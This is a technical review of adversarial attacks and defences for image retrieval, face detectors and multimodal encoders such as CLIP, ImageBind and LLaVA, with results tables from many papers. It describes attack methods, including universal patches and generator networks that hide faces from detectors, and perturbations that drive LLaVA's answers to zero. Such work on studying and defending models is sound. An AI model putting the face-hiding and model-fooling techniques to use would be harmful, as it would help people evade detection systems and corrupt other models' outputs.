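$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(x+z)\big]$$

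Two nearly identical images have nearly identical clouds of noisy copies, so their averages must be close, whatever the original network h does. If d is the margin measured with g, and F is the greatest length of an embedding, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$r = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{8F}\Big)$$

can make a correct nearest neighbour wrong. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

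With σ = 1, F = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.31. The experiments used images with 150,528 pixel values, so this radius allows for changing every value by about a fifth of a brightness level. The largest possible margin, 2, would give a radius of only 1.35, while changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 12. More noise increases the radius for a given margin, but noise with σ = 1 is already as large as the full brightness range and hides most of the picture. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the network on noisy images, which improved the results in every setting they tried.

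Computing the exact average is impossible, so they estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 1% chance of error. This took about three minutes per image. The uncertainty also reduces the margin they can prove, by about 0.07 with 100,000 copies and 0.22 with 10,000. As a result, they could not certify about 4% of the correctly retrieved images with 100,000 copies and 14% with 10,000.

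They trained on 11,318 classes of products and tested on 1,000 others. The certificate applies to new classes without retraining because it depends only on the images in the gallery. But it holds only if the gallery is unchanged, so it covers changes to a customer's query but not to a seller's product photograph.

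## Face detection

Before a system can match a face to an identity, a face detector has to find the face in a photograph and draw a box around it. The detector takes in pixels, as an image classifier does, and has only two classes, face and background. Defences designed for image classifiers may still not suit it, because it chooses between those classes thousands of times per picture and background has no typical appearance.

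### How a detector works

The main detector in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2019) works as follows:

1. A feature extractor, called the backbone, turns the picture into a map with one embedding for every four pixels in each direction.
2. At each position, the detector places four square candidate boxes, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide. An 800 × 600 picture gets 120,000 of them.
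3. For each box, the network computes a face score and a correction to the box's position and size.
4. The detector discards boxes that score below a threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap, it keeps the highest-scoring one, a step called non-maximum suppression.

SSD and YOLO, two widely used detector families, also do all this in one pass. Faster R-CNN first selects promising boxes, called proposals, then classifies and adjusts each one again.

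Training needs a rule for labelling the candidates. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Yang and colleagues label a candidate as a face if its IoU with a real face is above 0.6, and as background if it is below 0.4. Suppose a face fills a 64-pixel square. A candidate of the same size, shifted 10 pixels sideways, has an IoU of 54/74 = 0.73 and counts as a face. If it is shifted 32 pixels, the IoU is 32/96 = 0.33, so it counts as background although it contains half the face.

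### A class without a centre

In a face detector, Adv-DPNP's attraction term would pull sky, hands, furniture and half-faces towards a single prototype. Most candidates are background, so this term could also dominate the loss.

The same problem arises in research on learning new classes from a few examples. *Self-Support Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports that background pixels resemble one another less than pixels of the target object do. When the target is a dog, for instance, people and cars are both background. *Exploring Robust Features for Few-Shot Object Detection in Satellite Imagery* (2024) uses several background prototypes, one for each cluster of object-free areas, but justifies this by the limited range of backgrounds in satellite pictures, which vary far less than those in everyday photographs.

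Adding prototypes may not solve the problem. In *DiGeo* (2023), extra background centres helped only trivially, and too many clearly lowered accuracy. *Learning Multi-Modal Prototypes for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) instead builds background prototypes for each picture from boxes placed slightly off the real objects, which would cover cases like the half-face. Both methods are designed for learning from few examples, not for resisting attacks.

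### Two losses, one perturbation

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, extended adversarial training from classifiers to detectors. A detector's loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{loc}}$$

The classification loss L_cls penalises wrong labels, and the localisation loss L_loc penalises badly placed boxes. Both losses depend on the same backbone, so attacking either one harmed both tasks. But the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction.

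Suppose a picture has two pixels, and an attacker can change each by one unit. Raising the first pixel increases the classification loss by 3 and reduces the localisation loss by 1. Raising the second reduces the classification loss by 1 and increases the localisation loss by 2.

| Attack | Pixel changes | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On classification | +1, −1 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
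| On localisation | −1, +1 | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| On the sum | +1, +1 | +2 | +1 | +3 |

Attacking the sum raises the total most, but it raises each loss less than a dedicated attack does. Zhang and Wang wanted the detector to train on dedicated attacks, so each training step works like this:

1. Shift the picture to a random point within the budget.
2. From there, take one FGSM step that raises the classification loss.
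3. From the same point, take a separate step that raises the localisation loss.
4. Compute the total loss on both attacked pictures and keep the one with the higher total.
5. Update the network on that picture, using the original labels and boxes.

In the example, training would use the attack on classification, because its total of +1 beats −1.

They tested the method on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is calculated by ranking detections by confidence, much as the bird-sound experiments ranked clips. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the real object is at least 0.5. The table shows results for SSD with a budget of 8/255. DAG, an attack from earlier work, targets the labels of many boxes at once.

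| Training | Clean | Attack on classification | Attack on localisation | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Attacks on classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Attacks on localisation only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Attacks on the sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Choice between the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Choosing between the attacks gave the best overall robustness but lowered the score on clean pictures by 24 points. On COCO, a harder dataset with 80 kinds of object, the clean score fell from 39.8 to 27.8, while the score under the RAP attack rose from 2.8 to 16.5. Small objects were still difficult to detect.

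### Stronger tests and robust backbones

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) repeated the comparison using 20 steps of PGD, each a quarter of the budget, whereas earlier tests had used steps as large as the whole budget. Under the attack on classification, SSD scored 19.6 with Zhang and Wang's method and 20.7 when trained on the sum of the losses, so choosing between the losses gave no advantage over summing them in this test. A later defence, AARD, fell from a reported 41.5 to 0.7 because it relied on recognising attacked pictures and missed perturbations built up in small steps.

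Li and colleagues made a larger gain by starting with a backbone that had already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet, whereas detectors usually start with one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then continued adversarial training on the detection data, with a lower learning rate for the backbone.

| Faster R-CNN on VOC, budget 8/255 | Clean | Attack on classification | Attack on localisation |
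|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Zhang and Wang's method, ordinary backbone | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Zhang and Wang's method, robust backbone | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 |
| Attacks on the sum, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

Even with the robust backbone frozen, the detector scored 30.0 under the attack on classification. Most of its robustness therefore came from image classification, which is direct evidence that robustness can transfer between tasks. On COCO, with half the budget, the best version of Faster R-CNN scored 56.5 on clean images and 33.3 under attack.

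The attacks mainly made object detectors miss objects or mistake background for objects, and face detectors must also distinguish faces from background. Robustness was poor for small objects, and face detectors have to find faces only a few pixels wide.

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a perturbation can move the class scores. Its layers enforce this Lipschitz limit by construction, not through a training penalty. The part that adjusts the boxes has no such limit. On VOC, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, the attack on classification reduced ordinary SSD's score from 78.7 to 1.8 and LipSSD's from 56.6 to 16.6. Spread evenly over the picture, this budget changes each pixel value by only about 1.5 brightness levels, so these results are not comparable with those at 8/255.

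Lébé and colleagues also applied Zhang and Wang's training to a looser version of their own design. At an ℓ2 budget of 5, it scored 13.2 under the attack on classification, compared with 16.8 for ordinary SSD with the same training. But it scored 53.7, compared with 38.4 for SSD, under an attack that changes labels and was not used in training. The design does not yet provide certificates, partly because box adjustment and non-maximum suppression complicate the proof.

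### Latent-space training without prototypes

Xu, Huang and Pan (2020), in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, added a latent-space loss to a detector's adversarial training:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \beta\big(1-\cos(f(x'), f(x))\big) + \gamma\big(1-\cos(f(x'), f_T(x))\big)$$

Here f(x) and f(x′) are the backbone's averaged embeddings of the clean and attacked pictures, and f_T(x) is the clean picture's embedding in a detector trained without attacks. The weights β and γ set the strength of each term. Every picture has its own target, so the loss needs no common centre for background.

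On VOC, YOLO-V3 trained with three attack steps improved from 60.4 to 67.7 on clean images and from 20.1 to 24.1 under attack. The score under attack is an average over PGD with one, three, five and ten steps, which is a mild test.

Averaging over the whole picture mixes objects with background. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares embeddings position by position, weighting objects and background separately. It also keeps the detector's embeddings of clean images close to those of the original detector. On one VOC detector, the complete method scored 52.2 on clean images and 12.4 under attack, compared with 49.4 and 11.2 for the 2020 method. These scores use a stricter measure that averages over several IoU thresholds, and the attacks used at most four steps.

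Both papers tested detectors of everyday objects. There appears to be no published test of prototype-based or latent-space robust training on a face detector.

### Is box prediction a natural defence?

To hide a face, an attacker must lower the score of every candidate box that would reveal it. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, suggested that box prediction therefore "acts as a form of natural defense". They could hide a face in a single picture with a tiny change, but wanted one pattern that worked from different angles and distances. A small perturbation hid one person's face in all 60 video frames used to create it, but the detector still found the face in 16 of 20 test frames. With a large perturbation, it found the face in only one of the test frames.

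Results for single pictures showed that box prediction gives little protection against attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (Bose and Aarabi, 2018) trains a generator network to attack a Faster R-CNN face detector. The generator produces a perturbation for each picture, and its loss penalises both the perturbation's size and every proposal that the detector still classifies as a face. Training takes many steps and requires access to the detector, but the trained generator needs only one pass per picture.

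| Detection threshold | Faces found, clean | Faces found, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 of 600 | 8 of 600 |
| 0.7 | 597 of 600 | 3 of 600 |
| 0.99 | 563 of 600 | 0 of 600 |

Lowering the threshold hardly helped. JPEG compression at a typical quality of 75% raised the share of faces found from 0.5% to only 5%. Bose and Aarabi describe the changes as largely imperceptible, but they set no fixed limit on the size of the changes, so the attack's strength is hard to compare with PGD at 8/255.

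### Patches on faces

Lu and colleagues also tried to confine the perturbation to a small region, as a sticker on the forehead would, but these attacks on faces failed. Yang and colleagues succeeded two years later with a universal patch, a single pattern that works on many different faces. They fixed the detector's weights and adjusted the patch to maximise

$$L_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log S_i$$

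where S_i is the face score of candidate i, and the N candidates are those with an IoU above 0.6 with a real face. They trained on WIDER FACE, a large and varied collection of face photographs, and pasted the patch digitally onto the upper part of each face. It was half as wide as a square face box, so it covered a quarter of the area.

The table shows results on the easiest part of the test data with a detection threshold of 0.99. Recall is the share of real faces that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real faces.

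| Patch | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| Random noise | 99.1% | 54.9% |
| Optimised from random noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimised to avoid false detections too | 98.2% | 20.6% |

Covering part of the face explains only a small part of the damage. The optimised patch came to look like a face, and the detector often marked the patch while missing the real face. An attacker who wants to hide every sign of a face would prefer the patch in the last row, which hides fewer faces but causes few false detections. Shrinking this patch to 60% of its original size weakened the attack, and recall recovered to 62.5%.

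Average precision, the basis of the mAP scores above, can fail to reflect such an attack. If a patch lowers every face's score from 0.999 to 0.9 while background scores stay at 0.1, a detector with a threshold of 0.99 no longer finds any faces, but the ranking and the average precision don't change.

Patches also violate the assumption that an attack has a small norm. They are limited in area, but a pixel inside the patch can change from black to white, so training with a budget of 8/255 does not cover them. People notice the patch but still see a face, so adversarial training remains possible in principle.

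Results for other kinds of detector suggest that training on patches can be fragile. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between training patches against YOLOv10 and training the detector on those patches, and found that adversarial training alone was not enough. *AdROD* (2026) found that in driving scenes, such training worked less well when the patch type or target object differed from those in training. During training, *ARMOR* (2026), a defence for aerial photographs, places random rather than optimised patches on objects and masks out the background. It held up well against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

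## Encoders shared by images, sound and text

A face detector has to learn its classes from examples, but some newer encoders can recognise almost any class that has a name, because they place images, sounds and text in one embedding space. A photograph of a dog, a recording of barking and the words "a photo of a dog" should have similar embeddings, so the embedding of the words can serve as a ready-made prototype for the class.

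Radford and colleagues introduced the best-known example, CLIP, in 2021. It has one encoder f for images and another, g, for text. They trained both on 400 million images with captions, using a contrastive loss, as some image-retrieval networks do. To classify an image x, CLIP compares it with a text t_c for each class c:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_c))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

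Suppose the label "dog" has the embedding (1, 0), "cat" has (0, 1), and a photograph has (0.8, 0.6). The photograph's cosines with the two labels are 0.8 and 0.6, and with τ = 0.1 the probability of "dog" is 0.88. An attack that moves the photograph's embedding to (0.6, 0.8) changes the answer to "cat". Adding a third class takes only a new label, so the list of classes can change after training. The label embeddings serve as class prototypes, but nobody placed them far apart to improve robustness.

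Bind-style models extend the idea to more kinds of data. ImageBind links every other modality to images, LanguageBind does the same with text, and UniBind uses class centres built from descriptions that a language model wrote. Researchers can use such models to apply one robust-training method to several modalities.

### Six modalities under attack

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, attacked all three models with AutoAttack. The data included recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness, and point clouds, which represent solid objects as sets of points. The table shows accuracy before and after an attack with a budget of 4/255.

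| Data | UniBind | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 82.9% → 1.2% | 73.1% → 0.7% | 75.4% → 1.6% |
| Photographs (Places365) | 38.6% → 0.1% | 39.2% → 0.1% | 42.2% → 0.4% |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7% → 15.5% | – | 43.6% → 0.0% |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3% → 16.3% | – | 71.5% → 0.0% |
| Event camera (N-ImageNet) | 12.7% → 4.8% | – | – |
| Point clouds (ModelNet40) | 71.8% → 0.0% | – | – |
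| Thermal images (LLVIP) | 72.9% → 1.6% | 80.0% → 16.3% | 80.3% → 18.3% |
| Sounds (ESC-50) | 70.6% → 3.2% | 57.1% → 3.0% | 94.7% → 4.1% |

Their defence leaves the encoder φ unchanged and adds a small network, called a head, for each modality. They first train the head to reproduce the encoder's clean embeddings. They then attack the training inputs with a budget of 8/255, store the results, and train the head h on them with one of three losses:

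- **Distance** penalises the squared distance between the head's output for the attacked input and the original head's output for the clean one.
- **Cross-entropy** compares the head's output for the attacked input with the fixed class centres and rewards the correct class.
- **Contrastive** pulls together clean and attacked embeddings of the same class and pushes other classes away.

Liao and colleagues tested this defence only on UniBind. The next table again shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy at 4/255.

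| Data | Distance | Cross-entropy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.4% → 3.9% | 63.8% → 5.9% | 82.8% → 7.6% |
| Places365 | 34.9% → 5.6% | 34.9% → 11.6% | 36.7% → 7.2% |
| MSR-VTT | 38.0% → 20.6% | 62.9% → 61.3% | 43.8% → 35.0% |
| UCF-101 | 75.1% → 38.1% | 51.1% → 48.9% | 73.4% → 36.8% |
| N-ImageNet | 12.7% → 6.9% | 14.1% → 12.0% | 15.5% → 11.8% |
| ModelNet40 | 47.8% → 44.9% | 31.0% → 60.0% | 49.6% → 32.6% |
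| LLVIP | 63.1% → 73.2% | 74.5% → 97.6% | 83.5% → 26.7% |
| ESC-50 | 19.5% → 28.2% | 40.1% → 45.6% | 63.5% → 18.6% |

Cross-entropy to the fixed centres gave the highest accuracy under attack on seven of the eight datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy by 41 points on point clouds and 31 on sounds. The contrastive loss preserved clean accuracy better. Liao and colleagues claim a gain of up to 47.3 points at 4/255 with under 1% of the parameters trained, but no entry in their results matches that figure. Even with the best loss, the gains at this budget range from 96 points on thermal images to about six on ImageNet.

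A version that needs less compute trains only a low-rank correction to the head. When trained with cross-entropy, it kept clean accuracy on sounds at 70.5%, but its accuracy under attack was just 4.1%.

### Accuracy that rises with the budget

Some of these models were more accurate under attack than on clean data. With cross-entropy, accuracy on point clouds rose from 31.0% without an attack to 53.4% at 2/255, 60.0% at 4/255 and 61.5% at 8/255. A worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy, because a larger budget also allows every smaller change, including no change. The attacks therefore missed the perturbations that would have hurt the defended model most.

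Liao and colleagues do not say that they recomputed the test attacks through the trained head. If they computed them on the original model, the head could have learned to recognise the traces of an attack and work back to the correct label, much like the label leaking that Zhang and Wang warned about. The thermal images have only two classes, person and background, so the head would just need to reverse the original model's answer whenever it detected an attack. The results fit this explanation closely:

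| Budget | Undefended accuracy | Accuracy if every answer were reversed | Accuracy with cross-entropy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.9% | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

A head also cannot restore information that the encoder has lost. If an attacker can give a dog and a cat the same embedding, no later layer can tell them apart.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied LLaVA, which passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. They trained the parts after the ordinary CLIP encoder on attacked images, then computed new attacks through the whole system. Under the strongest attack, LLaVA's scores for describing images and answering questions about them both fell to zero.

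### Training the encoders themselves

Lu (2025), in *RLBind*, changed LanguageBind's encoders instead of adding heads. The first stage uses FARE, a method that Schlarmann and colleagues developed for CLIP in 2024. FARE trains an encoder φ so that attacked inputs stay close to the clean embeddings of the original encoder φ₀:

$$\min_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\varphi(x') - \varphi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

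This needs no labels, because an embedding that barely changes keeps nearly the same cosine similarity to every text. For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and the attacked one is within a distance of 1 of it, the cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 0.2.

The second stage uses text labels as fixed prototypes. Its loss is the sum of the cross-entropy on clean inputs, the cross-entropy on attacked inputs, and a penalty on the difference between the clean and attacked scores for each class. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a gradient attack at 4/255.

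| Modality | LanguageBind | After FARE | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 74.07% → 2.84% | 75.98% → 21.07% | 77.39% → 33.02% |
| Sounds | 94.75% → 14.25% | 83.75% → 14.50% | 92.50% → 18.00% |
| Thermal images | 81.66% → 21.22% | 62.52% → 48.81% | 85.00% → 85.00% |
| Video | 42.74% → 0.13% | 32.10% → 23.83% | 51.58% → 32.63% |

The same method gained 30 points on images but less than four on sounds. The thermal result is weak evidence. Lu used the full test sets after the first stage but only ten examples per class after the second. That would be 20 thermal images, so 85% would mean 17 correct. The different test sets also make the two stages hard to compare in the other modalities.

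On images, removing the penalty on score differences lowered accuracy at 4/255 only slightly, from 33.02% to 32.58%, so most of the second stage's benefit seems to come from ordinary adversarial training towards the text labels.

### One number, several meanings

Both studies used the same numerical budgets for every modality, but a budget of 4/255 allows a different change in each. In a photograph, it is four brightness levels. On the standardised spectrograms of the bird-sound experiments, it would change the energy in each cell by about 5%. In a point cloud that fits inside a sphere of radius 1, it lets every point move by 1.6% of the radius along each axis. In a depth map covering ten metres, it would be 16 centimetres.

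The results can therefore be used to compare defences within a modality, but not to show that sound is harder to defend than pictures. A fairer comparison would set each budget by what people notice, or by what an attacker could physically do. To change a thermal image from outside the camera, for instance, an attacker would have to alter the heat that reaches it.

Neither study tested attacks on depth maps or text. The text embeddings stayed fixed and served as the targets for the other modalities, so these experiments did not test the robustness of the text encoder.

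### Prototypes at several levels

Most work on robust CLIP models defends only the image encoder. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains this encoder on attacked images, using a cross-entropy loss that moves each image's embedding towards the text embedding of its class label. FARE instead trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of attacked images close to those the original CLIP produced for the clean images.

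*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds broader classes, so that a wolf is also a canine, a carnivore and a mammal. Each level has its own text prototype. To represent canines in general, the method averages the embeddings of different canines in the batch. It then searches for one perturbation per image that raises a weighted loss over all levels, with more weight on the specific ones.

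The embeddings lie in a Poincaré ball, a curved space in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. In a ball of radius 1, points at ordinary distances of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 from the centre are 1.10, 2.94 and 5.29 away from it in the curved space. Broad classes are near the centre and specific ones near the edge, where there is more room to separate them.

Dong and colleagues trained on ImageNet and averaged results over 15 datasets. Undefended CLIP was 64.90% accurate on clean images and 7.21% accurate under a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255.

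| Training, budget 1/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 37.62% |
| FARE | 59.67% | 37.18% |
| Subspace alignment (2025) | 61.70% | 42.18% |
| Hierarchical prototypes | 62.14% | 42.72% |

The hierarchy clearly improves on TeCoA but beats the best earlier method by only half a point. A version with broader classes in flat space reached 38.16%. This does not establish that the curved space provides most of the gain, because the curved-space figure comes from the complete method, which also includes extra loss terms.

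Dong and colleagues also prove that the largest possible margin between classes grows without limit near the edge of the ball, but the early prototype losses showed that wide margins alone do not make a network robust. The perturbation budget was also small. When they trained and tested at 4/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.71%.

### The limits of staying close to CLIP

FARE is convenient because a developer can put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. But keeping the new embeddings close to the originals may also preserve the originals' weaknesses. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a dog the embedding (0.72, 0.69), almost halfway between "dog" and "cat". FARE trains the new encoder to keep the embedding there, although a small shift toward "cat" would change the answer.

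Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint fundamentally limits robustness. They compared several image encoders inside LLaVA under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255. Caption scores measure how closely captions match descriptions written by people, and can exceed 100.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
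| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial pretraining on images with text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The encoder in the fourth row is the same size as CLIP's but was trained on attacked images from the start, using a huge collection of image-text pairs. It lost little clean performance and was far more robust than FARE. Unlike FARE, it was not tied to CLIP's embeddings, but it also differed in the amount and kind of training data. The encoder trained only on ImageNet was not tied to CLIP's embeddings either, and it did worse than FARE, although it was also smaller. Removing the constraint is therefore not enough, and large-scale adversarial training with text may matter more.

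Adversarial training of LLaVA helped only when it started from a robust encoder, and worked best when that encoder stayed fixed. Updating the encoder too lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

### Does protection cross between images and text?

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trained CLIP against attacks on both images and text. One loss matches attacked images with clean labels, and the other matches clean images with attacked labels. The text attack replaces one token in the label, usually in the class name, so it assumes an attacker who can tamper with the list of classes. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with an image perturbation budget of 1/255.

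| Trained against | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.16% | 0.79% | 13.65% | 1.80% |
| Image attacks | 53.47% | 32.64% | 13.42% | 9.93% |
| Text attacks | 51.54% | 3.14% | 50.75% | 8.01% |
| Both | 67.79% | 46.58% | 41.34% | 30.02% |

Training on attacked images gave no protection against text attacks, and training on attacked text gave almost none against image attacks. Training on both protected much better against the combined attack.

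On CIFAR-10, training CLIP on attacked text raised its accuracy under image attacks from 9.32% to 28.85%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data raised it to 63.93%, so the improvement probably came from adapting CLIP to the dataset rather than from robustness transferring from text to images.

Replacing a class name can also change its meaning, as word swaps can in text classification. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, therefore attacked single characters and, during training, rejected changes that created a new English word. Their method, LEAF, applies FARE's idea to the text encoder. For each caption, it tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, then tries 50 random characters there. The encoder learns to give the altered caption the original embedding. Attacking a batch of 128 captions took 3.2 seconds, versus 118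 seconds for a more thorough search.

They then paired ordinary and robust image encoders with ordinary and robust text encoders, in all four combinations. The image attack had a budget of 2/255, and the text attack changed one character in a news article.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, attacked images | AG News, attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.0% | 44.7% |
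| Robust | Ordinary | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.0% | 60.1% |
| Robust | Robust | 46.0% | 63.2% |

Making the encoder for one modality robust did not protect the other encoder. The two share an embedding space but not weights, so making one less sensitive to its input does not change the other's sensitivity. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that coordinate changes to both inputs.

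Results from Dong and colleagues may seem to conflict with this. Their model kept 40.53% accuracy under a word-replacement attack when trained only on attacked images, and 41.78% when also trained on perturbed text. However, both versions also trained part of the text encoder on labels at several levels, which could account for much of that robustness. The text perturbations were also tiny changes to token embeddings rather than word swaps, so they may have added little.

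### Prototypes for image-text hashing

To search large collections quickly, some systems turn each image or text into a short string of bits, called a hash code, and retrieve the items whose codes differ from the query's in the fewest places. Suppose an image has the code 10110010 and a matching text has 10110011, a difference of one bit. An attack that flips three other bits in the image's code raises the difference to four, and unrelated texts may then rank above the matching one. *DRFGD* argues that such systems are vulnerable because their codes are discrete and small.

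In *FPAD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use prototypes for both attack and defence. Their network learns prototypes that capture the meaning shared by images and text, and converts them into hash codes, which are strings of bits. These codes guide the creation of adversarial examples, and the network trains on those examples together with the original data. The method resembles the image methods that combine prototypes with adversarial training, except that it also converts the prototypes into hash codes.

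Yu and colleagues report that the trained system resists various attacks. The attack that defeated Pang and colleagues' fixed centres, aimed at the codes of wrong classes, would be a demanding further test. *DRFGD* instead leaves the search model unchanged. It separates the features that withstand attacks from those that do not, and uses the robust ones to guide a generator that counters the attack. An adaptive attacker would target the generator and the search model together, as with FaceGuard's purifier.
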